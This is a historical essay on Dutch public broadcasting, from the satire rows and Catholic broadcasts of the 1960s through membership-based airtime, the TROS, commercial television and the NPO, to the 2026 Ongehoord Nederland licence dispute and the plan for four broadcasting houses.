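On 9 November 1963 VARA began *Zo is het toevallig ook nog eens een keer* (roughly "that just happens to be how it is"), a satirical programme modelled on the BBC's *That Was the Week That Was*. It ran for three winters. Wigbold was its editor-in-chief, and one of its presenters was Mies Bouwman, who had become famous a year earlier with AVRO's 23-hour television appeal for a village for disabled people. According to a poll, 85 per cent of Dutch households had watched or listened to some of that appeal.

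The third programme, on 4 January 1964, included an item called *Beeldreligie* ("picture religion"), which described television addiction in the language of the Bible and the church. By then just over half of Dutch households had a television, and there was still only one channel. Many viewers were furious, and some sent anonymous abuse and threats. The political scientist Hans Daudt and the historian B. A. Sijes analysed the letters and concluded that most of the critical ones came from sincerely upset people who used no strong language. The prime minister's office criticised the programme the day after it aired, but Daudt and Sijes did not think this had prompted the letters.

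The VPRO had caused an earlier row in August 1957 with a documentary about the monarchy that included an interview with one of the mutineers from De Zeven Provinciën. Officials and newspapers were indignant, but Daudt found little sign that ordinary viewers were offended until they read about it. By 1964, a socialist association could offend a large religious public directly.

This does not quite match Wigbold's picture of people learning that their neighbours were harmless. The sociologist Paul Kapteyn thought the offended viewers were mainly Protestants and Catholics, though he added that many of them later adopted a freer view. *Beeldreligie* gave them some reason to believe what they had heard about VARA. The quarrel also divided people within the same pillar. Bishop Bekkers of Den Bosch was among those who defended the programme's makers, while a leading member of VARA's board had doubted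 after the first broadcast whether it should continue.

VARA's board considered ending the programme over the joke about religion, but said only that it regretted the hurt to viewers and that people had misunderstood the makers' intentions. It was less tolerant of a joke about a politician from its own side. In March 1966, after disturbances in Amsterdam, it cut a parody of the city's Labour mayor, and the whole editorial team resigned. Bank attributes the cut to the threat to public order and to the mayor's position.

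### Catholics on Catholic television

Some of the broadcasts that did most to loosen the Catholic pillar came from its own broadcaster, the KRO. On 21 March 1963, Bishop Bekkers spoke about birth control, in full vestments, on its current affairs programme *Brandpunt*. He said that married couples should decide the size of their families according to their love for each other and their conscience, and he did not condemn contraceptives. He had not sought the other Dutch bishops' agreement. When the Pope ruled against the pill in 1968, surveys found that a large share of Dutch Catholics did not intend to obey.

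*Brandpunt* also showed Catholic politicians quarrelling. In October 1966 the parliamentary leader of the Catholic party, Schmelzer, brought down a cabinet led by a fellow Catholic, Cals. That Friday the programme put Schmelzer on air against the chairman of the Catholic union federation, and it kept covering the party's divisions for several weeks. A decade earlier, a group of Catholic journalists had advised colleagues to keep such disagreements out of the press. Representatives of Catholic employers and farmers on the KRO's board now demanded an explanation from the broadcaster's chairman.

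Loyal Catholics were the people most likely to watch these programmes anyway, so the single-channel argument isn't needed to explain the programmes' effect. Thurlings's and Ellemers's accounts fit better. Television showed millions of people at once that a bishop had changed his mind about what he could ask of people, and that young journalists would no longer protect the party. The second half of Wigbold's argument, about journalists and deference, therefore seems stronger than the first.

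The new journalists had much in common, whichever association employed them. Viewers surveyed in the mid-1960s rated VARA's *Achter het Nieuws* highest among the current affairs programmes, with *Brandpunt* second. When the VPRO's members voted in 1968 on whether to cut its ties with liberal Protestantism, about sixty of the reporters covering the meeting were themselves members and voted in favour.

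### Were the pillars ever closed?

Many people remember the pillars as closed off from one another. The journalist Angelo van Schaik wrote in 2010 that a Catholic would never read a Protestant paper or join a socialist union. Van Dam thinks that histories built on this picture exaggerate how uniform and closed the pillars were, and then have to explain a sudden collapse in the 1960s.

He prefers to describe a slow change from "heavy" to "light" communities, terms he takes from the sociologists Jan Willem Duyvendak and Menno Hurenkamp. A heavy community has many social obligations and a dense network of organisations, and it defines most of a member's identity. People in a light community share only a few things and can easily belong to other communities. The Catholics of the 1930s were much closer to the heavy type than the socialists, who never founded their own schools. Both groups became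 lighter after the war, though the socialists did so sooner.

Some evidence from radio supports this. *Alleen de titel was ouderwets*, a study of the KRO women's programme *Moeders Wil is Wet*, which started in 1949, found that pillarization was never complete and that tradition and modernity were always in tension. The 1953 audience figures also fit van Dam's account better than van Schaik's.

Van Dam is persuasive about the pace of the change, but his account can be pushed too far. Nuis's Reformed family in Rotterdam, for example, had little to do with its Catholic neighbours. People could enjoy another pillar's variety show on a Tuesday evening and still choose their school, union and spouse within their own. The surveys show that audiences crossed between pillars, but they are much weaker evidence about the rest of life. The terms "heavy" and "light" also describe the change without explaining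 it. To explain it, van Dam cites several of the usual causes, including prosperity, social security and new religious ideas, and he agrees that radio and television widened people's view beyond their own community.

### Why membership held up

If people were leaving the pillars, the associations might have been expected to shrink. Hemels gives the membership figures, in thousands:

| Association | 1947 | 1950 | 1955 | 1965 | 1970 | 1975 |
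|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVRO | 86 | 285 | 312 | 385 | 807 | 827 |
| KRO | 85 | 275 | 439 | 567 | 516 | 542 |
| NCRV | 101 | 240 | 362 | 465 | 459 | 488 |
| VARA | 101 | 210 | 378 | 485 | 471 | 493 |

The KRO, the NCRV and VARA together had 1.52 million members in both 1965 and 1975. AVRO's large gain in members came mostly from a merger with the publisher of a popular television magazine. Only the small VPRO lost a large share of its members, falling from 227,000 in 1955 to 112,000 in 1970.

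The pillars lost their hold partly because the country was growing. Figures for radio and television ownership from CBS and Bank imply about 2.9 million families in 1954 and 3.8 million households in early 1968, an increase of roughly a third. The KRO's membership rose by only 18 per cent between 1955 and 1970, so it slowly fell relative to the number of households.

Membership also came to mean less. From 1969, anyone who subscribed to a programme guide automatically became a member of the association that published it, unless they asked for the guide alone. A household that only wanted the television listings could therefore be counted as Catholic support for the KRO. The membership figures for 1970 and 1975 are hard to compare with earlier ones for this reason, and they may hide a real decline after 1965.

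But the guides cannot be the full explanation, because the KRO's members still differed from viewers as a whole. In 1983, fewer than 10 per cent of its 611,254 members were not Catholic, according to The Christian Science Monitor, and almost half were over 50. People who had joined when the pillar was strong had apparently kept up their subscriptions, whatever else they watched.

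## What happened when airtime came to depend on membership numbers?

For decades the KRO's share of airtime stayed the same whether its membership rose or fell, and new associations could not get a licence. In 1965, after two commercial stations had found a way to reach Dutch homes without a licence, the government changed both rules. An association with enough members could now get a licence, and one that grew past certain thresholds got more airtime.

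### Stations at sea

Radio Veronica began broadcasting on 25 April 1960 from a Panamanian-flagged ship in the North Sea, as Hemels describes. It played pop music and earned its money from advertising, which the licensed stations did not yet carry.

Television followed on 15 August 1964, from a platform off the coast. According to Fasel and de Wolf (1978), in *Vertrossing, de TROS en nu verder*, the company behind it, the Reclame Exploitatie Maatschappij (REM), belonged to a shipbuilder, a bank and some foreign investors, and also sold shares to the public. Most of the Dutch population supported its station, TV Noordzee, according to van der Heiden and Brand's parliamentary history, *De entree van de sterke mannen*. Parliament quickly passed a law against the station, and the state closed it on 17 December 1964. Veronica's ship stayed on the air until 31 August 1974.

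Veronica and REM added radio and television programmes without taking airtime from other broadcasters. This weakened an old argument for rationing, that one broadcaster could gain hours only at another's expense.

### The cabinet crisis of 1965

The governing coalition consisted of the Catholic party, two Protestant parties and the liberals. The government had set up a committee, the Pacificatiecommissie (1964), to settle the broadcasting question, and it dealt first with advertising on the new second television channel. The ministers still could not agree on advertising or new broadcasters, and the cabinet resigned on 26 February 1965.

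Schmelzer, the Catholic parliamentary leader, tried to repair the coalition. The liberals told him that membership should not be the only test for admission. They wanted newcomers to have their own channel and 18 hours of airtime a week, when each large association had seven and a half. They probably had companies like REM in mind, which had viewers and shareholders but no members. The Catholics and the larger Protestant party, the Anti-Revolutionaries, refused.

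Schmelzer gave up after a meeting that ran into the early hours of 12 March. Van der Heiden and Brand report that he thought the parties could have agreed on how to divide advertising revenue, but not on who should get a licence and for how many hours.

The religious parties and the Labour Party did not want an election about television, because they hoped to protect the existing associations and commercial television was gaining support. The Catholics turned to Labour instead. On 30 March 1965 the parties reached an agreement on broadcasting, and the new government's interim rules took effect on 1 December.

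The rules admitted new associations but not companies. Advertising also began, but a separate foundation, the STER, sold it for the whole system, so advertisers did not deal directly with associations such as the KRO or VARA. The first television commercial ran on 2 January 1967.

### When membership first counted

The best date for when airtime came to depend on membership numbers is 1 December 1965. Dommering implies 1930, but that can't be right because the Airtime Decree set equal shares. Van Schaik gives the end of the 1940s, which is also too early.

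Hemels found no fundamental change in the system between the associations' return in 1947 and that date. A 1954 bill would have tied airtime to the number of licence-fee payers registered with each association, but it never became law. In March 1965 the coalition parties were still arguing about whether to base airtime on membership.

Parliament made the new system permanent in the Broadcasting Act of 1 March 1967, which came into force on 29 May 1969. The government was already using the Act's membership classes by October 1967, when it promoted a newcomer, the TROS, to the next class.

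### The formula

The main rules appear in the bill printed as the Eerste Kamer's *Nader gewijzigd ontwerp van wet tot regeling van de omroep (Omroepwet)*. An association had to exist mainly to broadcast, seek no profit, and offer a full range of programmes, including culture, information, education and entertainment. It also had to meet cultural, religious or spiritual needs among the population. Its airtime then depended on its size:

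- Class A, with at least 400,000 members, had a weight of 5.
- Class B, with at least 250,000 members, had a weight of 3.
- Class C, with at least 100,000 members, had a weight of 1, but never less than two and a half hours a week.
- An aspirant broadcaster needed at least 15,000 members. It got three hours of radio or one hour of television a week, or both, and had two years to reach 100,000.

Only members who held a radio or television licence counted, which in practice meant about one per household. An association that fell below its threshold had a year to recover before it lost hours.

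Tying airtime to membership numbers took away much of the discretion that the word "fairly" had given ministers in 1928. A minister who disliked VARA could not simply cut its share. The Act also limited supervision of content to programmes already broadcast, apart from special rules for films and emergencies.

The minister still had considerable power. He set the total number of hours, and the state reimbursed the associations' costs only after he had approved their budgets. He could also depart from the formula if it produced a disproportionate result.

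### The NOS

The Act also created the Nederlandse Omroep Stichting (NOS), the joint foundation that replaced the Radio Union and its television counterpart on 29 May 1969. It provided studios, coordinated schedules and made shared programmes. The shared programmes had to bring together all currents in society, including those without a broadcaster of their own. The law reserved between 15 and 40 per cent of radio time and between 25 and 40 per cent of television time for the NOS. This gave internal pluralism a much larger role than it had in 1947, when the "joint" radio programme was small.

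The associations were wary of the NOS. They complained, Hemels writes, that it competed with them from a privileged position, and they did not want it to follow the evening news with a programme of analysis. They held 14 of the 28 seats on its board, while cultural and social organisations filled seven and the Crown the other seven. Dommering thinks the associations kept the NOS from becoming a national institution like the BBC because they had a majority on the board, but they had exactly half. They could probably block a plan they all disliked, but they needed outside support to pass one of their own.

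### What one more member was worth

A single member could move an association into a higher class. At 399,999 members, an association had a weight of 3, and one more member raised it to 5. The next 100,000 members did not raise it further.

The hours Hemels gives for January 1975 show how much airtime could depend on a single member. Five associations were in class A and two in class C, so the weights added up to 27. Each class A association had 8 hours and 20 minutes of television a week, or 1 hour and 40 minutes per unit of weight, which implies a total of 45 hours. If one of the five had fallen to class B, the weights would have added up to 25, and that association would have had only 5 hours and 24 minutes. The member who took it past 400,000 therefore gained it almost three hours a week, more than a class C association's entire allowance.

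Most of those hours came from the other associations. With the same 45 hours to divide, each of the other four class A associations would have lost 40 minutes a week. *Verdwijnt in Nederland de indeling A, B en C-omroepen?*, a 1985 article, describes how much broadcasting staff disliked this, because they could lose their jobs if a rival was promoted. Notaries and accountants checked the membership counts, and people disputed how to interpret them.

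The table compares the hours in 1975 with those in The Christian Science Monitor's *How Dutch TV time is allocated*, from 1983.

| Class | Radio per week, January 1975 | Television per week, January 1975 | Television per week, 1983 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55 h 30 min (AVRO: 66 h 36 min) | 8 h 20 min | 9 h 6 min |
| B | No association in this class | No association in this class | 5 h 30 min |
| C | 11 h 6 min | 2 h 30 min | 2 h 30 min |

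Hemels wrote in 1975 that the government had been unable to apply the 5:3:1 ratio for some years, because the number of associations had grown and airtime had not grown enough. His own figures are closer to the ratio than this suggests. Excluding AVRO, the ratio of class A to class C radio hours was exactly 5 to 1. On television, class C had the legal minimum. In 1983 the ratio of class A to class B television time was very close to 5 to 3.

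AVRO was the real exception. It had passed 800,000 members, twice the class A threshold, and claimed to be a "super" broadcaster, a status that was not in the Act. It got no extra television time, but it had more radio time from October 1972. By 1975 its radio hours corresponded to a weight of exactly 6.

The new rule based airtime on membership thresholds, so it was not proportional to membership. AVRO, the KRO, the NCRV and VARA all had more than 400,000 members, so they remained as equal on television as they had been on radio under the Airtime Decree. In 1975 AVRO had 1.7 times as many members as the NCRV but the same television hours. The formula mattered mainly to associations near a threshold and to those trying to enter the system.

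### AVRO and the guides

AVRO was one of the associations near a threshold, with 385,000 members in 1965, 15,000 too few for class A. The KRO, the NCRV and VARA were all safely above that threshold. In 1967 (1966 according to Fasel and de Wolf), AVRO merged with a foundation that had no licence but published *Televizier*, a popular television magazine. By 1970 AVRO had 807,000 members.

The association had found most of these members without making any new programmes. The Act made this possible by counting guide subscribers as members and protecting the associations' old monopoly on the full programme listings. A household that wanted the full week's television listings therefore had to buy an association's guide, which normally made it a member.

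Tying airtime to membership numbers changed what the associations competed over. Fasel and de Wolf cite research finding that many people chose a broadcaster largely by the price and quality of its programme guide. Someone who chose between two guides by their layout could shift airtime from one association to the other without intending to.

### The TROS

The people behind REM used the new rules to return legally. On 4 November 1964, while their offshore station was still on the air, they founded the Televisie Radio Omroep Stichting (TROS). It had no religious or political programme. It had 60,000 members by March 1966 and rose quickly:

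| Date | Status of the TROS |
|---|---|
| 1 October 1966 | Aspirant broadcaster |
| 1 October 1967 | Class C |
| 1 October 1971 | Class B |
| 1 October 1974 | Class A |

By 1975 the TROS had 600,000 members, more than any association except AVRO. It offered light entertainment and a small, cheap guide, the *TROS Kompas*, published by a company it ran with the management of the newspaper *De Telegraaf*. According to Fasel and de Wolf, the newspaper made a profit from the guide and the TROS received a percentage. The TROS had met the condition that a broadcaster should not seek profit, but a commercial publisher was making money from its members.

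Those members had very little say. Almost all of them were guide subscribers, and hardly anyone paid the basic ten guilders just to belong. The TROS had no body in which members could question the board. It had tried to set up provincial committees, but they never really became active. The KRO's supporters had no legal rights as members either, but the Catholic organisations and the bishops could at least hold the KRO to account.

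Although Fasel and de Wolf were hostile to the TROS, they reported research that found its supporters tended to be young, urban and fairly well educated, watched relatively little television, and differed hardly at all from the average Dutch person in their politics. Many people had assumed that it appealed mainly to conservative viewers who wanted to slump in front of the set after work. In a 1975 survey, more than a third of the population preferred the TROS to every other broadcaster.

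### Other newcomers

The Evangelische Omroep (EO), like the older broadcasters, was founded for a cause. Conservative Protestants started it because they thought the NCRV had become too progressive. It went on the air as an aspirant in 1970 and entered class C in 1972. Under the 1930 rules, its founders could only have complained to the NCRV or stopped paying it, but now they could leave and take airtime with them. According to Hemels, the NCRV responded by paying more attention to the different currents within Dutch Protestantism.

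Some conservative Catholics tried to do the same to the KRO. They objected to its support for reform in the church, and one well-known Catholic politician gave up his membership because he thought its current affairs programme *Echo* was biased to the left. In 1971 the conservatives founded a rival, the Rooms Katholieke Zender. By early 1975 it had only about 8,000 members, and the KRO was growing again. Membership numbers had roughly shown whether enough Catholics wanted another broadcaster, which no minister should have had to decide.

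The entry rules grew stricter as more groups applied. On 1 January 1974 the government raised the minimum for an aspirant broadcaster from 15,000 members to 40,000. About twenty organisations had tried and failed to qualify since 1966. Hemels's first membership figure for the EO is 30,000, so the later threshold might have kept it out. Small groups could still apply for a few minutes of airtime under a separate rule, or appear in programmes made by the NOS.

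After Veronica's ship stopped broadcasting in 1974, the station organised its listeners into an association, with the slogan "You are young and you want something", and joined the public system in 1975. Dommering thinks it benefited from its image as a popular station that the state had taken away from its audience. It eventually got as much airtime as the other large associations, and stayed in the system until it went commercial in 1995.

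### "Vertrossing"

By the mid-1970s the Dutch were using the word *vertrossing*, roughly "becoming like the TROS", for a change they saw in television. Nearly everyone who used it was complaining. For Wigbold, a former VARA journalist, it meant thinking only about what the public liked. Others were more positive. Stalpers, another commentator quoted by Fasel and de Wolf, thought ordinary people were finally getting something for themselves.

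Fasel and de Wolf attribute the change to competition for members. The broadcasters' joint research service began measuring audiences continuously in 1965. Once losing members could mean losing airtime, money and jobs, the associations watched the ratings closely and soon dropped programmes that did badly. Quizzes, films and foreign series drew more viewers than documentaries and cost less. They also offended no one, so viewers could no longer easily tell which association had made them.

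The membership threshold is a better explanation for the NCRV following the TROS than for AVRO doing so. The NCRV had 459,000 members in 1970 and would have dropped out of class A if it had lost many of them. AVRO would have had to lose half of its members. It may have wanted the extra hours of a "super" broadcaster, or more income from its programme guides.

It is also hard to tell how much changed. Fasel and de Wolf give no count of programmes before and after the TROS arrived, and light music and variety shows had long been staples of Dutch radio. Fasel and de Wolf thought the TROS was a symptom of a change already under way, though it sped that change up. Hemels also warned against treating the membership rule as the only cause. But under that rule a socialist association could lose airtime to a rival with better quizzes, which is unlikely to have encouraged it to take risks.

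By 1978 Fasel and de Wolf saw some associations turning back towards particular groups. VARA was courting supporters of the left again, and the KRO was looking for older Catholics and for young people who had not quite left the faith. Fasel and de Wolf thought this was more a marketing strategy than a revival of belief, and had so far seen little change in the programmes.

### Was membership a fiction?

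Dommering thinks the membership count had become "entirely fictitious" as a measure of how much airtime an association deserved, because members were just people who bought a guide. In 1972 a committee under the Labour politician J. Nagel proposed that the public vote for broadcasters every four years to decide their airtime. Researchers held a trial vote in 1974, and Dommering's claim can be tested against Hemels's comparison of the results with each association's share of members.

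| Association | Share of all members | Share of votes in the 1974 trial |
|---|---|---|
| AVRO | 26.9% | 14.8% |
| KRO | 17.0% | 12.6% |
| TROS | 15.8% | 25.3% |
| VARA | 15.7% | 18.1% |
| NCRV | 15.3% | 14.8% |
| EO | 4.8% | 3.3% |
| VPRO | 4.5% | 11.2% |

Membership greatly overstated support for AVRO, which had bought a magazine, and understated support for the TROS and the VPRO. For VARA, the NCRV and the EO, membership and support were fairly close. The phrase "entirely fictitious" is therefore too strong, although a single trial is weak evidence. In a smaller comparison from 1972, the VPRO had only 3 per cent.

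The formula also limited the damage, because AVRO's extra members brought it no extra television. Nagel's plan would have given class A status to every association with more than 12 per cent of the vote. On the trial figures, AVRO, the NCRV, the TROS, VARA and, narrowly, the KRO would have qualified. The VPRO would have moved up to class B, and the EO, with less than 4 per cent, would have lost its place. The minister for culture, van Doorn, who had chaired the KRO until 1973, rejected the idea of elections.

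Dommering's charge is stronger against the KRO. Fasel and de Wolf cite a forecast of what would happen if people could choose a guide and a membership separately, and everyone who paid dues counted, not just licence holders. In that forecast, the EO, the VPRO and Veronica would gain many members, while AVRO and the KRO would lose half of theirs. Halving the KRO's 1975 membership would have left it with about 271,000 members and put it in class B. Its equal standing with VARA may have depended on people who wanted the television listings.

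Dommering acknowledges, however, that the open system brought new social trends into an arrangement built for the old pillars. The EO is the clearest case, since its founders felt that no existing association adequately expressed their conviction. Veronica represented a generation more than a belief, but the associations of the 1920s had largely ignored many of the people it represented. The government could not stop the offshore stations from being popular, but the open system brought their supporters under the same rules as everyone else.

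The same openness let in broadcasters that did not share the system's purpose. The TROS and Veronica wanted more entertainment in the style of American commercial television. They had to organise as associations to get it, and the older associations then had to compete with them for members.

In the mid-1980s Brinkman, the minister responsible for broadcasting, proposed to stop the contest for members by fixing airtime for ten years at a time. According to *Verdwijnt in Nederland de indeling A, B en C-omroepen?*, he argued that the KRO, the NCRV, VARA, AVRO and the EO each represented a particular current and that a fixed licence would secure its place. The list did not include the TROS or Veronica, which had gained most from tying airtime to membership.

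## How did commercial television change the system, and what is left of it in 2026?

In 1964 the Dutch state closed a commercial television station on a platform in the North Sea. In 1989 another commercial station began broadcasting to the Netherlands from Luxembourg, and the Dutch government could not stop it. Cable, satellites and European law had ended the associations' shared monopoly on television made for the Dutch.

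### Cable and the European court

Cable reached most homes in the Netherlands earlier than in other European countries. At the start of the 1980s nearly 80 per cent of households were connected, according to Dommering, and municipalities owned almost all the networks. Each network could carry six to twelve channels. The government feared that competitors would use the spare channels, so it required a licence for any new service on the cable. It worried less about foreign stations that cable operators picked up from the air, because these were the public broadcasters of Britain, Belgium and Germany.

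Private satellites removed that protection, since a commercial company abroad could now supply every Dutch cable network at once. In response, the government tried to keep such companies out of the Dutch advertising market by banning cable operators from carrying foreign commercial programmes aimed at a Dutch audience. It presumed that any programme in Dutch or with Dutch subtitles was aimed at that audience.

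The Bond van Adverteerders, the advertisers' league, challenged the ban, and on 26 April 1988 the European Court of Justice ruled in its favour. European law protects trade in services between member states, and the Court found at least two such services: the cable operator carried the foreign channel's signal, and the channel sold advertising time to Dutch companies. The Court considered the ban discriminatory because it stopped foreign broadcasters from earning money from advertising, while the Dutch associations could do so through the STER, the foundation that sold advertising for all of them.

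The government then tried a less direct rule, which let foreign channels carry advertising for the Dutch market only if they organised its sale in much the same way as the STER. The government argued that this was needed to keep Dutch broadcasting varied and non-commercial. In two judgments of 25 July 1991, the Court accepted that a country may restrict services to protect pluralism, but it rejected the rule as out of proportion to that aim. It reasoned that the Netherlands could protect pluralism through suitable rules for its own broadcasters, without making companies in other countries copy them.

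The Court did not change the associations, their licences or their airtime, but the government could no longer keep other broadcasters out, and the whole arrangement had depended on its power to do so. In 1930, the division of two radio stations among five associations covered nearly everything a Dutch household could hear in its own language. By the 1990s, the division covered only the public channels, and commercial broadcasters operated outside it.

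### RTL-Véronique and the loss of viewers

The station in Luxembourg was RTL-Véronique, which the Luxembourg company CLT ran with Dutch producers and aimed solely at the Dutch. The public broadcasters argued that Dutch producers were sending Dutch programmes out of the country and back again to escape Dutch law. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, disagreed. It treated the station as a foreign service because CLT held the licence and answered to the Luxembourg authorities for the content.

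Veronica, a former offshore station that had become one of the Dutch associations, helped to set up the new channel with financial and other support, and the channel at first used a version of its name. The media regulator, the Commissariaat voor de Media, fined Veronica heavily for this. Veronica replied that European law let it invest where it liked, but in 1993 the European Court upheld the Dutch restrictions. A country could therefore impose strict rules on broadcasters inside its public system, though not on foreign competitors. This gave an association interested mainly in popular entertainment a good reason to leave the public system, and Veronica left in 1995.

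The government soon allowed commercial television within the Netherlands as well, since banning it no longer served much purpose. By 1996 about seven national Dutch-language commercial channels were competing with three public ones. The public channels had about 40 per cent of the audience, compared with more than half over the previous five years. That year they also lost the league football rights to Sport 7, a new commercial station that paid more than a billion guilders for seven years. One of its owners was Philips, which had paid for most of the Huizen transmitter in the 1920s.

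Dommering thought the associations were badly placed to compete. Viewers with a remote control choose between channels and like to know what sort of programmes each one offers. A public channel then might carry a Catholic documentary, a quiz from the TROS and an evangelical talk show on the same evening, so it had no character of its own. He concluded that broadcasters competing with one another could not also compete with the market.

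### Did viewers get more variety?

More channels do not necessarily offer a wider range of programmes, because each may chase the same large audience. In *Impact of Moderate and Ruinous Competition on Diversity* (2001), Richard van der Wurff and Jan van Cuilenburg found that moderate competition made the supply of programmes on Dutch television in the 1990s more diverse. Ruinous competition, roughly competition too fierce for channels to cover their costs, made it more uniform. On their account, the first commercial channels could have increased variety and later ones reduced it.

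They used two standards of diversity. Supply has "reflective" diversity if it matches the public's existing preferences in proportion, and "open" diversity if different preferences get equal room however many people hold them. The Airtime Decree had resembled the open standard by giving AVRO, the KRO, the NCRV and VARA equal time, while the 1967 Act had resembled the reflective standard by tying time roughly to membership. A system can do well on one standard and badly on the other, so a claim that commercial television increased or reduced diversity means little unless it is tied to one of them.

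Studies of this kind usually sort programmes by type, such as news, drama, sport or quizzes. This is a reasonable way to measure viewers' choice but a poor measure of external pluralism, because ten current affairs programmes by broadcasters with opposing convictions would count the same as ten by a single newsroom. The figures could therefore fail to show the loss that Perquin or the founders of VARA would have minded most.

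### From the associations to the NPO

Before commercial competition, each association filled its own hours. Competition gave the government a reason to put someone in charge of the channels as a whole. In 2002 a new body, the NPO, took over the coordination of public broadcasting from the NOS. Each association still shared responsibility for a "home channel" with a few others. A 2004 report found that the public system had no common vision and that the home channels left gaps in the programming. The home-channel model ended in 2006, and the NPO has scheduled all three channels since then.

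Under the Media Act, the associations are still responsible for the form and content of their programmes, while the NPO coordinates programming and distribution, according to State Media Monitor's profile *Nederlandse Publieke Omroep (NPO)*. Dommering defended external pluralism on the assumption that when one association said something, another would say the opposite at another hour, but that hour now depends on the NPO. An association remains free to say what it wants, but even a strong programme loses much of its audience in a poor slot.

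A government that controlled the NPO could therefore do a lot of damage without censoring anything. The law tries to prevent this by limiting the minister's power over appointments. The minister recommends the members of the NPO's supervisory board, which chooses the executives. But an independent committee helps to select candidates, and the minister must normally follow the board's own recommendation. A minister who rejects it must give written reasons and inform the lower house.

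The financial safeguards are weaker. In 2000 the government replaced the licence fee with funding from general taxation. In 2025 about 92 per cent of the money in the NPO's accounts, including what it passes on to the broadcasters, came through the ministry, though some of that was advertising revenue. The NPO's calculations for 2027 include a cut of about 111.7 million euros, equal to roughly 11 per cent of what the ministry paid in 2025. Several smaller channels will close at the end of 2026. A cut of this size can affect what broadcasters make even if no minister dislikes a particular programme.

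### The eleven associations

The public system of 2026 has eleven associations and two broadcasters without members, the NOS for news, sport and national events and the NTR for education and culture. Of the associations that existed before 1975, only the VPRO and the EO still have their old names and separate organisations. Budget cuts pushed others to merge, AVRO with the TROS, the KRO with the NCRV, and VARA with BNN, a youth broadcaster founded by former Veronica staff.

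The merged broadcasters have far fewer members than their predecessors. The KRO and the NCRV had just over a million members between them in 1975, while KRO-NCRV had about 402,000 in 2021. The combined membership of AVRO and the TROS fell from more than 1.4 million to 315,000. Many of the earlier members had joined to get a programme guide, so the decline is not simply a loss of conviction. But the KRO's merger with a Protestant broadcaster does suggest that conviction has weakened, since Perquin would probably have refused it.

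The newer associations represent a different kind of group, and none has schools, unions and a party behind it, as the KRO once had. Max serves older viewers, Human is humanist, and WNL and PowNed are on the right or like to provoke. Zwart, founded by the rapper Akwasi, wants to make television more diverse.

Entry still depends on membership. Under the current rule, a group with 50,000 paying members gets a provisional five-year licence, and it needs 100,000 to stay permanently (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Public broadcasters to be merged into four "houses" from 2029*). The 100,000 threshold has not always been decisive, since Human, PowNed and WNL each had fewer members than that in 2021 and all three remain in the system.

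### Ongehoord Nederland

Ongehoord Nederland ("unheard Netherlands", or ON) entered the system in 2022 with about 55,000 members. DutchNews.nl's *Minister given permission to axe far-right TV broadcaster* (2026) describes it as far-right. ON says it speaks for people whom the other broadcasters ignore. The founders of the EO made the same claim in the 1960s, and the membership rule exists so that no official has to judge whether such a claim is justified.

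But an association that enters the system also accepts common rules. In 2016, before ON joined, the public broadcasters' council (the College van Omroepen) adopted the first version of a journalistic code on ethical and accurate reporting. The broadcasters share channels and a legal duty to provide reliable programmes, so if one ignores the code, the joint service falls short of that duty.

The dispute began almost immediately. *Dutch Media Authority rejects request to take enforcement action* (Ó Fathaigh, 2023) reports that the NPO fined ON three times, including 84,000 euros in July 2022 and 131,000 euros in April 2023, both for systematic violations of the code. The NPO also asked the media regulator to take action, but the regulator refused on 17 April 2023. A request to the government to withdraw ON's licence also failed, and ON stayed on the air. During that procedure, the ministry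 asked the other associations why they no longer wanted to attend the joint meetings on journalism.

In June 2026 the other broadcasters said they could not work with ON and asked the minister responsible for the media, Rianne Letschert, for "appropriate measures". ON's director, Peter Vlemmix, answered that the NPO and the broadcasters were treating ON unjustly and that ON was willing to cooperate (Nieuws.nl, *Directeur ON! hekelt NPO-houding*, 2026). That August an ON talk show caused an uproar with a clip about Hitler, and leading politicians called for the broadcaster's removal. *Een dreigend verbod van ON! reikt verder dan ON! alleen* (Knieriem, 2026), a column opposing a ban, points out that they included the parliamentary leader of D66, Letschert's own party.

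On 3 September the regulator announced that ON no longer met the legal requirements. On 7 September the NPO asked Letschert to withdraw the licence, and she began the procedure the next day, saying she had no other choice. The regulator had found failings in ON's compliance with the law, its use of public money and its journalism, according to Hart van Nederland's *Minister Letschert over intrekken licentie ON!* (2026).

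The law allows a minister to withdraw a licence on three grounds, and Gore-Langton writes that Letschert used all of them:

- The regulator has punished the broadcaster twice within five years.
- The broadcaster no longer meets the legal requirements.
- The NPO reports that it refuses to cooperate with the others.

This procedure is much better than the one that removed the freethinkers in 1936, when De Wilde simply objected to their opinions. In 2026 an independent regulator had to reach its own findings first, and its refusal in 2023 suggests that it does not automatically do what the NPO asks. ON also gets public money, so it is reasonable to ask how ON spends it.

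The third ground is more troubling because the other broadcasters compete with ON for airtime and funds, and some of them had stopped attending meetings with it. By refusing to work with a newcomer, they can help create the breakdown in cooperation that then counts against it. In 1934 AVRO and the NCRV turned down the hours that the government had taken from VARA, whereas in 2026 the established broadcasters asked the government to act against ON. They may well have been right about ON's journalism, but competitors can easily misuse a rule that gives them a say in who stays.

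A dispute about journalistic standards is also hard to separate from one about opinions. The NPO acknowledged that it could not base its request directly on its own assessment of ON's programmes, so it relied on the consequences for cooperation. When a member of parliament asked whether the August broadcast had played a part in the decision, Letschert's reply, *Antwoord op vragen van het lid Van Houwelingen over het voorgenomen besluit* (2026), referred to the grounds in her letter of 8 September. *Rechtse partijen sceptisch over intrekken licentie ON!* (Nieuws.nl, 2026) reports that several right-wing parties were sceptical about how she had reached the decision. The two sanctions and the regulator's verdict are the stronger part of her case, because they would still stand if every other broadcaster had been friendly to ON.

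The withdrawal was still only a proposal in November. ON submitted a written defence, and on 11 November Vlemmix went to the ministry in The Hague to explain it in person. He argued that there was "absolutely" no reason to withdraw the licence, according to Nieuws.nl's *Peter Vlemmix positief over gesprek met minister* (2026). Letschert then had to make the final decision, and ON can challenge a decision against it.

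### Four houses

On 11 September 2026, three days after starting the procedure against ON, Letschert published a bill that would overhaul the whole licensing system. From 2029, four "broadcasting houses" would replace the eleven associations. The NOS and the NTR would merge under the name NOS. Membership would no longer affect whether a broadcaster could enter the system or had to leave it, and no new broadcasters could join.

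Each house would be a foundation with one executive board, one supervisory board and its own staff. Directors and supervisors could serve at most two four-year terms and would then have to wait two years before taking a similar post elsewhere in public broadcasting. The houses could keep the old broadcasters' names. They would have more say over their programming than the associations have now, because the NPO's role would shrink.

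The bill does not assign associations to houses, but most associations have already chosen partners. The membership totals below come from the 2021 figures.

| Intended partners | Combined members, 2021 | Earlier associations they continue |
|---|---|---|
| KRO-NCRV, Max and WNL | 871,000 | KRO, NCRV |
| EO, VPRO and Human | 684,000 | EO, VPRO |
| BNNVARA and Zwart | 465,000 | VARA |
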